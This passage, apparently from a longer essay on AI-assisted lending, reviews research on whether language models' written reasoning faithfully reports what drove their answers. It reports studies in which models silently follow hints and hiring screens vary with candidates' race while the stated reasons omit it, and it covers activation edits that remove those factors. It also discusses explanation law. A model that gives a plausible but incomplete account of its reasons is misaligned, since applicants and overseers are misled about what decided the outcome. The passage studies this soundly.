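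One method is to ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model's answer changes, the hint is probably the cause, because nothing else in the question is different. The researcher then reads the model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint's influence.

Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. He used 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the six kinds of hint, some appealed to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user suggests, and others involved the grading system, metadata, or unethically obtained information. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

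The working acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and sycophancy (53.9%), although Young had expected metadata and grading hints to be acknowledged least often.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the working and in the final answer that users normally see. The working acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 28.6%. He takes this to suggest that the models recognise the influence internally and leave it out of the answer. A more modest explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the working. On either reading, a bank that keeps only the final answer discards much of the evidence.

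These percentages depend on how one measures them. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. It evidently takes some judgement to decide whether a passage presents a hint as an influence or merely mentions it.

Whether a model's working acknowledges a hint may depend as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 445 logic puzzles. Its working acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the same pattern held for loan decisions, the working might be least informative about considerations that usually lead to the right answer, such as a good proxy.

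*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions, with no artificial hints added. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

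Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's working can help people detect bad behaviour even if it does not match the model's internal process perfectly. This seems right when the working is incriminating. If a language model writes that a loan applicant comes from the wrong part of town, the bank has found a fault it should investigate. If the working mentions only her debts, the bank has learned much less, because many models often leave out what changed their answer.

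### Hiring decisions and the reasons given for them

Exam questions are very different from decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whether job candidates should get an interview. They used real CVs from the information technology sector and varied the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, and male or female. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

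In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected candidates of one race for interviews more often than those of the other, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, whose weights are public, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

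The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity to see whether it was responsible, but similar gaps remained. The permissible-reasons condition applies regardless of which group benefits. The employer had excluded race and sex as reasons, but the decisions still varied with them.

The gaps were also hard to predict. The 6-to-9-point gaps appeared when the models answered only yes or no, and disappeared when the models had to write reasoning first. They returned when the request also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who had tested the version with written reasoning might have concluded it was safe, and then brought the bias back by becoming more selective.

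For the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, using both keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, so its stated reasoning might have been more faithful. In one condition, it selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 of the CVs, the decision changed when the name did. Again, none of the reasoning mentioned race or gender. Some of these changes could have been random, but random changes would not produce a significant gap in one direction.

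A manager who read any one of these justifications would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The fault appears only when someone runs the same CV under two names and compares the results, which no candidate can do.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. A model that needs many steps to solve a mathematical problem may have to write down the steps it uses. Screening a CV doesn't require such steps, so a model can give a plausible justification that omits a factor that changed its decision. Loan applications seem closer to CVs than to mathematics. Asking for written reasoning did remove the gap in one condition, so the reasoning can influence a decision even when it is an incomplete account of what influenced it.

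The experiment covered only two races and two genders, and the requests typically included no detailed job description. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be a different size in their successors. Young's 2026 results are at least a reason not to assume that newer reasoning models report every influence on their answers.

### Changing what the model represents

The instructions against bias told the models not to use race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop them from being able to. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, so that moving along the direction makes the concept more or less prominent. The method works in four steps at each layer:

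1. Collect the model's activations on a separate set of invented scenarios, and average them for each of two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other and adjust for scale. This gives a direction, u, of length one.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move every activation, v, to the midpoint.

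For a single characteristic, the last step is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and v′ is the activation after the change. Suppose the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 3 moves up by 1. Both end at 4, so the later layers can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The rest of each activation is unchanged.

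Karvonen and Marks applied this to race and gender in four models with public weights. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. Most of the models lost little general ability. On a broad test of academic knowledge, two models lost less than half a point and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

The most informative result concerns CVs that signalled race through a college affiliation rather than a name. Karvonen and Marks added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Moving the activations to the midpoint reduced this bias too, although the direction came from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

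This is evidence that the models had inferred the candidates' race and used it, rather than just reacting to particular names or words. Swapping one name for another cannot establish that, because it leaves open what about the name mattered. The evidence therefore helps with the requirement about what a model represents, which is the hardest to test from outside. Karvonen and Marks draw the inference cautiously, since a college also signals prestige and region, but they regard the effect of the change as their strongest evidence that race was involved.

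A lender could use the same technique to look for ethnicity in a language model, but it would need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide. It would also have to know which characteristic to look for, and nobody would think to look for a direction that corresponds to being called Aloysius. Removing an excluded reason can satisfy only the negative form of the condition. To satisfy the positive form, the lender would still have to show that the applicant's finances influence the recommendation.

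### People misreport their reasons too

In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. They gave reasons that shoppers normally have for choosing stockings, much as the language models gave reasons that employers normally have for choosing candidates.

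Findings like this support the charge that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that human decisions are opaque too, and that it is unreasonable to demand much more transparency from machines. We don't expect a judge, for example, to explain a ruling by describing her neurons. London makes a similar argument about doctors.

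Uwe Peters replies in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022) that this overlooks how giving a reason affects what people do later. A loan officer who tells a colleague that she refused an applicant because of his debts commits herself to treating such debts as a ground for refusal. If she approves someone with the same debts the next day, the colleague can ask her why, and she has a motive to avoid that. The reason she gave therefore influences her later decisions, even if it was not why she refused the first applicant. This makes her stated reasons a better guide to her future conduct than their accuracy about her past decisions would suggest. Explanations of an AI system's output do not normally affect its later outputs in this way.

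This is currently mostly true of the language model in the lender's office. In the simplest setup, the model starts afresh with each application, and the reasons it wrote for the last one have no effect. The bank could change this by adding the model's earlier reasons to each new request or by using them in further training. But the hiring experiment suggests that giving a model the right principle may not be enough, since the gaps appeared even though all the models had explicit instructions against bias.

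Peters's argument is also limited when applied to humans. An officer who cites debts but responds to accents can keep her stated reasons consistent by finding another respectable reason whenever she wants to refuse someone. Her commitment to those reasons constrains her only as far as colleagues compare her decisions, and she can easily justify either decision on a borderline application.

In a related defence of human explanations, Buijsman says that they are imperfect but that other people can assess them when deciding whether to agree. People would probably not bother to explain themselves if doing so did not improve their joint decisions. Assessing explanations helps when the officer's argument is bad, but it helps less when an officer, or a language model, gives a good argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

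None of this means that people must know everything about how a system works before they may rely on it. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a defence of using opaque AI in science, Peters observes that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the research.

It seems fair to hold a model to a higher standard than a loan officer, even though the double-standard objection is right that officers' reports of their own reasons deserve suspicion. Evidence about a model is easier to collect. The lender can give a model the same file a thousand times with only the name changed, and can also alter the activations if the model is suitable, but it cannot make an officer forget a file and assess it again. A fault in a model also does more damage, because a single model may decide every application the bank receives, while one officer's prejudice affects only the people she sees.

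### What the law requires lenders to explain

European law gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too low. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had arrived at the rating. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what this covered.

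The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency believed the information included trade secrets, it had to give it to the responsible authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

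The ruling requires an explanation of what the agency actually applied, which means its operative reasons and not merely a good justification. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. An explanation of this kind can be true and still leave out an excluded reason. For example, with its threshold at 0.8, Model C approves only people who have low debts and live in the north. A northerner with heavy debts would learn that lower debts would have got her the loan, but not that her postcode had counted in her favour. A southerner with low debts would learn that postcodes mattered, because his was the only thing he would have had to change.

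In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender must state the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

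A bank that used Model A could therefore write that it refused an applicant because of her debts. A bank that used Model B would have to name her place of residence, even if her debts would have justified the refusal. If a bank used a language model and copied the model's paragraph about debts into its refusal letter when the applicant's name had made the difference, the letter would be inaccurate, even if nobody at the bank meant to mislead her.
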